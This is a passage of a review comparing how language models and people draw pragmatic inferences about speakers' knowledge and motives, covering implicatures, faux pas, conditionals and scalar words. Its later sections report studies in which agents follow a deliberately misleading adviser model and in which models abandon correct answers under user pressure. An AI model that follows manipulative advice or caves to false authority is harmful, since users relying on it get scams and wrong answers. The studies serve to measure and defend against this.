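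The researchers removed more than a third of the human trials because the participant had misjudged what the speaker knew, but they did not filter the model's answers this way. This favoured people, because their scores cover only trials in which they had understood that part of the story. Jones and colleagues also warn that they devised the scoring themselves and that it may not be a reliable measure of reasoning about minds. These problems are less likely to explain the reversed answers, which don't depend on the scoring.

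### The broken heater

The indirect request task is easier to follow because it involves no betting. It consists of 16 pairs of stories that Sean Trott and Benjamin Bergen published in 2020. In both stories of one pair, a heater is broken and Jonathan says the same thing, that it is cold. He is probably asking someone to turn the heater on if he was away when it broke, but he is more likely just complaining if he knows it is broken.

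People were significantly less likely to call the remark a request when the speaker knew about the problem. Text-davinci-002 gave "yes, it is a request" a higher probability than "no" in every story, so it scored 50 per cent, because "yes" was correct for half of them. The researchers also found no significant effect of the speaker's knowledge on how strongly the model favoured "yes".

The averages don't show this contrast well, because people scored only 63 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from the model's accuracy. People can reasonably disagree about these stories, since someone who knows that the heater is broken might still be asking for a blanket. But unlike the model's answers, people's answers changed with what the speaker knew. With so few stories, the test could have missed a small effect in the model, but it would probably have detected one as clear as the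 human effect.

The result also helps to explain why the same model scored well on indirect requests in the study by Hu, Floyd and colleagues. In that study, the woman pointing at the full bag of garbage really is making a request. A model that treats every such remark as a request would do very well on those items, but would get only half of the heater stories right.

Text-davinci-002 showed some sensitivity to what characters know. In the false-belief task, it gave the object's new location a higher probability when the character had been able to see the move. Jones and colleagues suggest that models may have specific difficulty using such information to interpret a remark. To interpret Jonathan's remark, a listener has to notice that he was away, remember this, and apply it when he speaks. A model could fail at any of these steps. Their suggestion seems plausible, although the tasks also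 differ in other ways. In the false-belief task, the model only had to complete a sentence about where the character would look, which is much closer to what it learned to do in training.

Across four sizes of GPT-3, accuracy on these items improved with model size only for the "some" version, from 17 to 50 per cent. It stayed around 50 per cent or below for indirect requests and didn't improve significantly for number words. The researchers took this as a sign that models might need more than the statistics of language to match people.

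### Working out what Paul believes

In all of these stories, the listener learns what the speaker has seen before interpreting the remark. In ordinary conversation, people often have to infer what the speaker knows from the words. For example, someone who says that "at least four students" passed an exam usually gives the impression of not knowing the exact number, as *Can Vision-Language Models Infer Speaker's Ignorance?* (2025) discusses. A question can also reveal what a speaker believes. If Paul asks, "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?", he seems to take it for granted that Julian does, whereas if he asks whether John *thinks* so, he may have no idea himself. Linguists call the inference from "know" a projection inference, because Paul's apparent belief carries over even though he is asking a question.

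In *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, Pan and Bergen (2025) used this inference to compare language models with an RSA model. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on materials from an experiment that Judith Degen and Judith Tonhauser ran with people in 2021. The materials combined 20 statements, such as "Julian dances salsa", with 20 verbs, such as "know", "think" and "pretend". The models read a fact that made the statement more or less likely, for instance that Julian is Cuban or that he is German, followed by Paul's question. They then rated, from 0 to 1, how certain Paul was that Julian dances salsa.

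People take both the verb and the fact into account. All three models gave higher average ratings when the fact made the statement likely, but GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o relied on the fact too much. When the fact made the statement unlikely, they gave similarly low ratings for most verbs, almost as if they had been asked whether Julian dances rather than what Paul believes. GPT-4 distinguished more clearly between verbs, but the facts affected its ratings less.

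The RSA model covers only "know" and "think". It represents the strength of the speaker's belief as a number, $b$, and the listener estimates it from the question $u$:

$$L_1(b \mid u) \propto w_u\,S_1(u \mid b) + (1 - w_u)\,P(b)$$

Here $w_u$, which depends on the verb, is the probability that Paul is asking about John's state of mind. If he is, the listener considers what a speaker with belief $b$ would have said. If he is instead asking whether Julian dances, his wording reveals little about his own view, so the listener uses $P(b)$, how likely the statement was before Paul asked.

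Pan and Bergen measured how well each set of ratings predicted people's ratings for these two verbs, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit where lower values are better. They also calculated how far each set was above or below the human ratings on average.

| Source of the ratings | AIC | Average difference from people, "know" | Average difference from people, "think" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
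| GPT-3.5-turbo | 380.4 | −0.28 | −0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 309.3 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 342.0 | −0.12 | −0.22 |
| RSA model | 221.6 | +0.14 | +0.22 |

The RSA model had the best fit overall. Adding its ratings to those of any of the language models significantly improved the prediction of people's ratings, while adding a language model's ratings to the RSA model's did not. Yet its ratings were no closer to people's on average. For "think", they were too high by about as much as GPT-4o's were too low, and for "know", GPT-4's ratings were the closest to people's. The RSA model fit best because its ratings rose and fell with people's, and this kind of analysis does not penalize a constant error in one direction.

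Pan and Bergen conclude that a system may need explicit representations of belief to draw these inferences as people do. The comparison gives some support to this, but it favoured the RSA model. Researchers had set that model's adjustable values using human ratings for these same two verbs, along with people's own estimates of how likely each statement was. The language models did not have this data. Their answers also depended on the wording of the question. When Pan and Bergen asked whether Paul *believed* that Julian dances salsa, GPT-4 no longer distinguished between the verbs as people do, but its ratings followed the likelihood of the statement more closely. A formula built around the speaker's belief captured a pattern in people's judgements that these three models missed, but a better language model might still learn that pattern without the formula.

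### Newer models

Few researchers have varied what the speaker knows in tests of more recent models, although many tests include "some". A high score on ordinary "some" items is little evidence that a model takes account of the speaker's knowledge. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B recognised every "not all" implicature in their test even when they never saw the speaker's sentence, so the models must have found "not all" the more likely answer from the start. Varying the speaker's knowledge helps because this expectation alone can't produce the correct answer for both an informed and an uninformed speaker.

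Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Entertain, then Cancel*, a study of reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering. Users can often set how much such a model thinks, and the study measured how the amount of thinking changes the model's reading of words such as "some". For one part of the study, the researchers wrote 50 short scenarios in which the speaker had checked either all of the objects or only some of them.

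A panel of at least five annotators with PhD-level training judged 24 of the scenarios. They found the word "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked everything, and acceptable whenever she hadn't. They agreed on their answers through discussion, so the results show that the scenarios have clear answers, but not how often one person working alone would give them.

The researchers then measured how much more often each model chose the "not all" reading for a fully informed speaker than for a partly informed one. A listener who always got it right would show a gap of 100 points. The gap was close to zero in Qwen3 and OLMo, two families of models with downloadable weights. For Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on, it was 4.2 points. The exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, which had a gap of 84.0 points with its thinking set to low effort.

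A gap near zero can mean that a model infers "not all" whatever the speaker knows, or that it infers "not all" too rarely for a difference between the two speakers to show. The second explanation is plausible for Qwen3-32B, because thinking made it much more literal. On a separate set of ordinary "some" sentences, it chose the "not all" reading 65 per cent of the time without thinking and only 15 per cent with it.

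More thinking didn't help gpt-oss-120b either, as its gap fell to 62.5 points at high effort. Kou and colleagues compared several accounts of what thinking does. If drawing the inference takes effort, or if thinking strengthens a skill that a model already has, more thinking should widen the gap. If models start with the "not all" reading and then use their thinking to check what the sentence strictly entails, more thinking should make that reading rarer for both kinds of speaker. Kou and colleagues take the narrower gap as support for this last account, but the evidence comes from one model, and the same increase in effort didn't significantly change how that model read ordinary "some" sentences.

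Even the smaller gap is far larger than any GPT-3 showed, so the flat results across GPT-3's sizes predicted later models' performance poorly. Those results may still hold for models trained only on text, because gpt-oss-120b was also trained in reasoning and GPT-3 was not. The strongest public models of late 2026 may do better still, but Kou and colleagues report these gaps only for models with downloadable weights.

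The scenarios also don't show how gpt-oss-120b reached its answers. It could have taken account of what the speaker was in a position to say, or it could have learned that "some" is fine whenever a story mentions an incomplete inspection. Goodman and Stuhlmüller's number words would help distinguish these explanations. If Laura has looked at two of the three letters and reports one check, a model using the shortcut would no longer rule out any higher number, whereas a model that worked out what she could have seen would still rule out three.

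## Do models recognise why a speaker said something?

A listener who knows what a speaker has seen can still misread a remark by mistaking the speaker's motive. Someone who calls a friend's new curtains horrible may be cruel, or may not know that they are new. Psychologists use stories about blunders, hints and sarcasm to test whether people can tell why a speaker said something, and researchers have given the same stories to language models. More recent experiments test whether models trust advice less when the speaker stands to gain from it.

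### Hints, irony and strange stories

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five tests to people and to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion parameters. One was the false-belief task, and the others covered irony, hints, social blunders (faux pas) and "strange stories" like those Jones and colleagues used, about remarks that aren't literally true. Models and people answered in their own words. To get a hint right, for example, they had to say both what the remark meant and what the speaker wanted done.

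The study ran each test 15 times on each model, on the GPT models in April 2023 and on Llama 2 that autumn. It had 1,907 human participants, of whom 250 took these five tests, about 50 per test.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False belief | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| Irony | Better than people | Worse | Worse |
| Hints | Better than people | No significant difference | Worse |
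| Strange stories | Better than people | No significant difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse than people | Much worse | Better |

The irony result is fairly strong evidence because the test also included sincere remarks, which a model that called everything ironic would have got wrong. GPT-3.5 recognised all the sincere remarks but missed some of the ironic ones, while Llama 2 made mistakes on both.

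Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, relay the criticism that GPT-4 may have memorised tests that had been public for years. But Strachan and colleagues had written new items for every published test, and GPT-4 did no worse on the new hints and strange stories than on the old ones, so it can't simply have remembered the wording. Strachan and colleagues concede that new items are a weaker check for false belief and faux pas, where every story has the same structure.

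### The new curtains

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her best friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The reader has to say whether anyone said something they shouldn't have and what it was, then answer a question about the plot, and finally say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. Strachan and colleagues scored only the last question, and the expected answer was "no" in every story.

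GPT-4 did significantly worse than people here, and GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong. Yet both models recognised that someone like Jill would feel hurt. When they made errors, they nearly always answered that the story didn't make clear whether the speaker knew. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker did know.

That answer is defensible if taken literally, since the story never mentions what Lisa knew. A reader infers "no" from her motive. A best friend wouldn't insult curtains she knew Jill had just bought, so Lisa can't have known. GPT-4 might have been unable to make this inference. It might also have considered several explanations equally likely, or found the right one most likely but declined to commit to it.

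To separate these possibilities, the researchers asked the models whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. With this wording, GPT-4 chose "didn't know" for every story in every session. GPT-3.5 also improved a great deal but still missed the faux pas about 9 per cent of the time.

A model that always assumes ignorance would also get a perfect score, so the researchers wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one, Michael was an awkward boy at school who wrote poetry. Years later, he meets his former classmate Amanda at a reunion. In the faux pas version, she tells him she hopes the awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't coming. In the neutral version, she asks where the bar is. In the last version, she asks Michael whether he still writes poetry, which suggests that she knows who he is.

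People and GPT-4 both chose "didn't know" more often for the faux pas than for the neutral version, and "knew" more often when Amanda asked about his poetry. Llama 2 did not distinguish the question about poetry from the one about the bar, and it reported that somebody had said something offensive in every version. Its near-perfect score on the original test, which was higher than people's, therefore came at least partly from a tendency to report a faux pas and to answer that the speaker didn't know.

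GPT-4 thus failed the original question mostly because it avoided committing to an answer. When asked for a best guess, it drew the inference, and its inference depended on what the speaker had said. Even with the new wording, it declined to choose in 17 of 90 answers when Amanda asked about Michael's poetry, whereas people did so in none of their 298 answers. In the neutral version it declined in 42 of 90, which seems reasonable, because asking for the bar reveals nothing about whom she remembers.

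Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI made GPT-4 cautious by training it not to invent facts. That would explain why it did well on hints, where it could speculate freely, but they didn't compare GPT-4 with a version that lacked this training.

### Newer models tend to see kinder motives

Later models score close to the maximum on the strange stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave a set of them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, asking whether a character's statement was true and then why the character made it. All four models got full marks on lies, jokes, white lies, pretend play and misunderstandings. GPT-5 also got full marks on sarcasm and on double bluffs, in which someone misleads by doing the obvious thing.

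Claude and Grok-3-mini lost marks on the same sarcastic remark. A boy is cleaning the kitchen when a pack of flour falls and bursts. His father comes in and exclaims at how clean the kitchen is. Both models considered sarcasm but concluded that the father hadn't noticed the mess yet. They seem to have misjudged what he could see from where he stood, then based their explanation of his remark on that mistake.

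There is less evidence on faux pas. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, the newest being GPT-5.1, on 46 tasks, including faux pas. Most scores on tasks involving non-literal language were between 80 and 95 per cent. But the models had to pick one of four answers, so the test provides little evidence of whether they would commit to an answer in an open reply. GPT-5.1 had an advantage because the researchers had used it to generate many of the items.

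*Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 detected 92 per cent of faux pas, compared with 95 per cent for neurotypical adults. Each story was worth up to six points, so a model could earn most of them without answering the question about the speaker's knowledge. Neither study shows how a model from 2025 or 2026 would answer the original question about Lisa.

A correct answer about Lisa depends on assuming that she meant well. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) found that models make this kind of assumption more readily than people do. Their story was about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated the physician's character and motives on six-point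 scales, and five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, did the same.

Models and people largely agreed that reporting the fraud reflected better on the physician than silence, but they disagreed about the physician's motives. In the smaller group, people rated a physician who reported as no more eager to help others than one who stayed silent (a change of −0.01 points), but 0.66 points more eager to harm a colleague. Every model rated the wish to help 0.65 to 3.52 points higher when the physician reported, while ratings of the wish to harm changed little or inconsistently. The largest increase in the wish to help came from gpt-oss-120b, which had adjusted best to a speaker's knowledge in the experiments on "some".

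People's suspicions about the physician may be unfair, so the models' ratings aren't necessarily wrong. But a listener who usually expects good intentions could be easy to mislead.

### How far should a listener discount paid advice?

Epistemic vigilance is the ability to judge which speakers and messages to trust, including whether a speaker is competent and means well. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested language models on speakers' motives. Their standard was a rational model by Kerem Oktar and colleagues, which extends the reasoning of the RSA model to speakers who may be selfish.

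The RSA speaker wants the listener to have accurate beliefs. In this model, the speaker wants the listener to do something, and values each action $a$ by a mixture of what the listener gains, $R_L$, and what she gains herself, $R_S$:

$$R(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is her benevolence, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone purely altruistic. She then favours utterances that would lead a trusting listener to actions she values:

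$$P_S(u) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_a R(a)\,\pi_L(a \mid u)\Big)$$

Here $\pi_L(a \mid u)$ is the probability that the trusting listener takes action $a$ after hearing $u$, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the speaker picks her best option. A vigilant listener reasons backwards from the utterance, as in RSA, to judge how likely this speaker would have been to give the same advice if it were bad.

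Suppose that a product is equally likely to be good, with a gain of 1 for the buyer, or bad, with a loss of 1. The speaker can recommend it or keep quiet, and a trusting listener buys only on a recommendation. With $\beta$ at 2, the model gives these results:

| Benevolence ($\lambda$) | Speaker's commission | Chance she recommends a good product | Chance she recommends a bad one | Probability that a recommended product is good |
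| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 97% | 60% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 5 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 50% |

A selfish speaker who earns a large commission recommends the product whether or not it is good, so the listener learns nothing about the product from her advice. A large commission also makes a kind speaker's advice less informative, but the listener can still learn something from it.

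### From stated incentives to real adverts

Wu and colleagues first checked whether models distinguish advice from information that nobody meant to share. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a blurred picture, then saw the estimate of another player who had an easier picture. The prompt described this estimate either as advice from the other player or as an answer the model had secretly seen. Both models shifted their estimates further towards the secretly seen answer, as people had in an earlier experiment. They also shifted further when the players were cooperating than when they were competing.

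A second experiment stated the speaker's motives outright. In scenarios about finance, property and medicine, four people of varying closeness to the listener each recommended an option, with four possible rewards for recommending it. The language models rated how good the option was. In separate conversations, they rated how much they trusted each person and how attractive each reward was. The researchers put these trust and reward ratings into the rational model and compared its predictions with the language models' ratings of the options.

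| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The top four models, none of them reasoning models, discounted advice much as people did. The three reasoning models did worse, and DeepSeek-R1 did worst. Its correlation with the rational model was 0.79 when the advice was for DeepSeek-R1 itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the advice.

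These vignettes make vigilance fairly easy because the prompt states the reward, and each model rated all 16 combinations of person and reward in one conversation, where the changes between them were visible. For a more realistic test, the researchers took transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the product names. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated each product, the channel's trustworthiness and the value of the deal to the channel. The correlation between the product ratings and the rational model's predictions now ranged from −0.01 to 0.19, depending on the model and prompt.

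Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the range to 0.03–0.31. The fit was generally better for short transcripts than long ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that other details in the text distracted the models from the speaker's motives.

That may be part of the explanation, but the drop probably exaggerates the failure. Every segment was a paid advert, so incentives probably varied less than in the vignettes, which would tend to lower the correlation. The rational model also ignores what the presenter reveals about the product, which a sensible listener might take into account. The researchers had no human ratings of the adverts to show how closely people would have followed the rational model.

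### When the adviser is lying

More recent work looks at agents, models that take actions to carry out tasks. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on three kinds of task. In four tasks, the agents had to find a safe download among websites that spread viruses. In ten, they had to pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, and in another ten, they had to choose the one code change that fixed a security flaw.

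At every step, GPT-5, acting as an adviser, gave the agent a suggestion. The adviser had the right answer and was instructed either to help the agent or to mislead it. The agent was told only that the suggestion came from outside.

On average, the agents solved about 71 per cent of the tasks without advice, 91 per cent with helpful advice and about 31 per cent with malicious advice. Malicious advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 75 percentage points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks. Agents that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting bad advice.

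The researchers then asked the agents to rate each suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). Helpful suggestions averaged 0.54 and malicious ones −0.47, so the agents could usually tell them apart when the prompt required it. Robinson and colleagues attribute the failures to naive trust. The gap between what the agents could judge and what they did resembles GPT-4's behaviour with the curtains, although these agents committed themselves too easily. However, the agents rated the actions, not the advisers, so an agent could recognise that a listing looks like a scam without working out why anyone would recommend it.

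The researchers tried two remedies. One was a warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative. The other was a procedure that chooses an action without seeing the advice, rates the advised action separately, and uses this rating, $v$, to update its trust in the adviser, $\lambda$:

$$p = \frac{(1+v)\,\lambda}{(1+v)\,\lambda + (1-v)(1-\lambda)}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + 0.5\,|v|\,(p-\lambda)$$

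Here $p$ is the updated probability that the adviser means well. If the adviser and the agent disagree, the agent follows the adviser only when $\lambda$ is higher than the agent's estimated success rate without help.

| Change in tasks solved, in percentage points | Warning | Procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious advice, all tasks | +18.1 | +36.4 |
| Malicious advice, websites | +28.3 | +41.7 |
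| Malicious advice, listings | +25.0 | +45.0 |
| Malicious advice, code | +0.8 | +22.5 |
| Helpful advice, all tasks | −15.6 | −17.2 |

The procedure undid most of the damage from malicious advice, but also removed most of the 20-point benefit of helpful advice. This is probably because of the trust formula, in which trust starts at 0.5 and becomes $0.5 + v^2/4$ after one suggestion with a positive rating $v$. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time by itself will therefore override its own choice only if it rates the suggestion at about 0.9 or higher, far above the average for helpful advice. Much of the protection comes from ignoring advisers in general.

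Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, found a similar trade-off when users disputed a model's answers. They selected questions that a model consistently got right or wrong, and had a simulated user argue for a different answer. When the user claimed authority, Llama 3.3 70B accepted a wrong answer 97 per cent of the time and a correct one 99 per cent of the time. An instruction to change answers only on good grounds cut these rates to 11 and 38 per cent.

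To separate good judgement from stubbornness, Basta and colleagues used a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is how often the model gives in when the user is right, $F$ is how often it gives in when the user is wrong, and $z$ converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. A model that gives in equally often in both cases scores zero. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. Citing a textbook that the model couldn't consult made five of the seven models more likely to give in. It also made DeepSeek-V3.2 and all three Ministral models worse at telling whether the user was right.

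The user cited real books when right and invented ones when wrong, but otherwise used the same words. A model could therefore tell a correction from manipulation only by checking the answer again. The GPT-6 models' high scores probably reflect how well they did that, and are weak evidence that they recognised a motive.

The same researchers also had the models act as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven never made the change without confirmation, in 960 conversations each. One of the five was Llama 3.3 70B, which had given up nearly every correct answer under pressure. With a clear rule and a reliable message to check, these agents didn't need to work out what the user intended. The agents that followed GPT-5's malicious advice could judge it only by what the adviser told them and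 their own reading of the websites, listings and code.

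## Do models adapt their reading to the sentence, or apply one fixed rule?

"If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" and "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" have the same form, but people usually understand them differently. The first suggests that you won't get the money unless you mow the lawn, because a speaker who planned to pay you anyway would have no reason to mention mowing. The second doesn't suggest that the oven is empty if you aren't hungry. Hunger can't put a pizza in an oven, so the speaker must be mentioning it because you will only care about the pizza if you are hungry. A listener with a single rule for "if" will misread at least one of these sentences.

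Standard logic supplies neither reading. It treats "if A, then B" as false only when A is true and B is false:

| A | B | "If A, then B" | "If and only if A, then B" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | False |
| False | True | True | False |
| False | False | True | True |

The logical "if" leaves open whether the speaker will pay if nobody mows the lawn. Linguists call the stronger reading in the last column "conditional perfection" and sentences like the pizza example "biscuit conditionals." Listeners often take the second half of a biscuit conditional to be true whether or not the first half is.

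### Lawns and pizza

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether people and models make this distinction. They gave short texts to 313 speakers of Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish, and to 25 models in all four languages. In the critical items, the condition was false. In one, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, but nobody has mowed it, and the flowers still need watering. The expected answer to whether Paul got the money, based on what Mary says, is "no". In another, John isn't hungry, there is pasta in the fridge, and Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven." The expected answer to whether there is pizza in the oven is "yes".

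People gave the expected answer to over 88 per cent of the critical lawn sentences and about 57 per cent of the pizza sentences. Evcen and Barner had earlier found similar rates of 82 and 58 per cent among English speakers. Models did as well as people on control items, where the condition was true and the text stated the outcome, but much worse on the critical items. Most models followed one of two patterns.

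| Pattern | Number of models | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the truth table for "if" | 12 | GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gpt-oss-120b |
| Reads every "if" as "only if" | 8 | Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2, Grok 4 Fast, GPT-4o-mini |
| Neither | 5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Falcon 7B |

Llama 3.3 70B gave the expected answer to 35 of 36 lawn sentences but only 6 of 36 pizza sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it to 4 lawn sentences and 1 pizza sentence. Falcon 7B did better on pizza than on lawns, apparently because it tended to answer "yes" to everything. Results did not differ significantly between open and closed models, or by language, architecture or reasoning training. Even gpt-oss-120b, which had distinguished clearly between informed and uninformed speakers who said "some", answered according to the truth table here.

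Morosi and colleagues conclude that models handle literal meaning well but don't use context to go beyond it as people do. This may be too harsh on the twelve truth-table models. A model that always answered "no" would get every lawn sentence right, and one that always answered "yes" would get every pizza sentence right. Gemini 2.5 Pro got almost nothing right on either, so it must nearly always have answered that it couldn't tell, which the researchers counted as an error. That answer is defensible, because Mary's words don't exclude the possibility that Paul earned €50 by cooking dinner. GPT-4 gave a similar answer about Lisa and the curtains, but drew the right inference once researchers asked which explanation was more likely. Nobody asked the models that question about Paul. But people who read the same cautious wording mostly answered "no".

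The researchers sorted people's answers into "true", "false" and "undetermined", but models' answers only into "true" and "false". If they counted "not necessarily" as "false", a model that gave this cautious answer would be marked right on the lawn example and wrong on the pizza example, just like a model that reads "if" as "only if". Some models may therefore be in the wrong group.

People's answers also varied more than the phrase "human-like reasoning" suggests. More than two fifths of their answers about pizza were not the expected ones. The wording may partly explain this, because "If you're hungry, there's pizza" is an invitation, while telling a third person about John's hunger is odder. Each participant saw only three critical sentences of each type, and the averages don't show how many people used one rule throughout. But if 88 per cent answer "no" about the lawn and 57 per cent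 answer "yes" about the pizza, at least 45 per cent must have done both, and so can't have used one rule throughout. For Llama 3.3 70B, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 14 per cent.

A large difference between a model's scores on the two sentence types is not evidence that it adapts, either. A model that answered "no" every time would show a difference of 100 percentage points. Morosi and colleagues describe GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4 Fast as differentiating strongly between the sentence types because each model's accuracy on them differed by more than 60 points.

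The pizza sentences better test whether a listener considers the speaker, because researchers disagree about whether the "only if" reading is a pragmatic inference at all. *Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives* describes an argument by Noveck and colleagues that a pragmatic inference should take people extra time or appear later in childhood, and that existing studies show otherwise. Promises may also have their own customary reading. *The Processing of Negation and Polarity* reports that earlier researchers suggested promises and threats are especially likely to get the "only if" reading. Zevakhina and Prigorkina then varied how much the listener stood to gain or lose, and found no evidence that this changed how often people read "if" that way.

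Models can also match people's answers by using a shortcut. In *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) studied the background assumptions of "if" sentences. Someone who hears "If Theo is late, his wife will call" normally assumes that Theo has a wife, although some theories predict only the weaker assumption that if he is late, he has a wife. Four families of models, including Llama and Gemma, broadly agreed with people, but when the researchers analysed what drove the models' answers, they found shallow pattern matching.

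### Some words imply more than others

Scalar implicatures vary in strength too, which linguists call scalar diversity. People readily infer "not all" from "some", but rarely infer "not hot" from "warm". A model would draw too many of these inferences if it had learned only the general rule, and too few if it kept to literal meanings.

GPT-4 drew too few inferences in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert, 2024). The test used 152 items from earlier experiments, in which about 40 people had judged each inference. In one item, Mary says that a problem is hard, and the question is whether she thinks it is not unsolvable. At least half of the participants drew the inference in only 37 items, so always answering "no" would match the majority 76 per cent of the time. GPT-4 answered "no" to at least 90 per cent of the items. It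 even rejected the inference from "likely" to "not certain", which most people accept, explaining that "likely" doesn't rule out certainty.

In a separate test of word meaning, GPT-4 was among the best models at ranking adjectives by strength, for instance putting "certain" above "likely". But on the inferences it scored 0.70, while the much smaller Flan-T5-xxl scored 0.82, on a measure that gives "yes" and "no" items equal weight. That comparison somewhat favours Flan-T5, because Lin and colleagues tried three ways of scoring its probabilities and reported the best, which they couldn't do for GPT-4.

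Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested three sizes each of Flan-T5 and Qwen2, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on 60 word pairs with 100 sentences per pair. In one format, the model judged a single conclusion, such as whether "The movie is good" implies that the movie is not excellent. In the other, it chose between "not excellent" and "excellent". Cho ranked the pairs by how readily they trigger the inference and checked whether the models' answers followed that ranking.

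Most of the Flan-T5 results followed the scalar diversity order to some degree. Qwen2's answers also followed it when the model judged one conclusion at a time. When it had to choose between two conclusions, its answers showed no trend along that order in eight of nine combinations of model size and prompt, and several of these models picked the "not" sentence almost every time. Cho counted that choice as accurate for every pair, so a model could get a perfect score only by ignoring scalar diversity.

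The flat results may not reflect a rule about meaning, though. The "not" sentence was always option 1, so a model that tended to answer "1" would produce the same pattern. Requiring a choice may also have favoured the "not" sentence, because neither conclusion follows from "The movie is good", but "not excellent" is the more reasonable of the two. When the two sentences were scored by probability instead, the same Qwen2 models mostly favoured the one without "not" for all kinds of pairs. However, sentences with "not" are longer and may be less probable for that reason alone. Cho also reports no correlation with the rates at which people draw each inference, so even a slope in the right direction shows only a rough resemblance.

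Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, looked for this variation inside four open models, using 121 word pairs. The method adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a sentence) to push the representation of the weaker word's sentence towards that of the "not" sentence. Pushing every pair equally hard removed the differences between pairs. When Cho pushed some pairs harder than others, the results correlated with the models' original preferences at 0.27 to 0.39. Cho takes this to mean that the models encode graded sensitivity, but the differences in the results come partly from the design, because Cho set the strength of each push in advance according to the pair's grade.

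Models can also draw an inference in the right direction but vary its strength too little. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate someone's ability from 1 to 5 after sentences with "even" or "only". If *even* Mike can bake a cake, baking one is presumably easy, and Mike is probably not much of a cook. If *only* Mike can, he must be good at it. People's ratings averaged 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only". The model's ratings averaged 1.41 for "even", and it gave a 5 in every "only" trial.

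Brousse and Radpour ran the model 20 times on each sentence, but they point out that repeated runs only add noise to one model's judgement, while 20 people would differ in how they interpret the sentence. The lack of spread is therefore weak evidence of a fixed rule. The model also gave 5 to all thirty "only" sentences, whatever the person was doing, which is stronger evidence.

### A kettle for $10,000

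Numbers need especially flexible interpretation. If a friend says that her new electric kettle cost $10,000, she probably means that it was too expensive. If she says $50, she may mean roughly $50, but if she says $48, she probably means exactly $48. Linguists call the loose reading of round numbers the pragmatic halo.

Justine Kao and colleagues explained these readings in 2014 with an extension of the RSA model. In the basic version, a listener can never settle on a meaning that is literally false. The extension gives the speaker a choice of goals. Let $s$ be the true price, $a$ whether she finds it too high, and $g(s,a)$ the part of this that she wants to convey:

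$$S_1(u \mid s,a,g) \propto L_0\big(g(s,a) \mid u\big)\,e^{-C(u)}$$

The listener doesn't know her goal, so he adds up over the possibilities:

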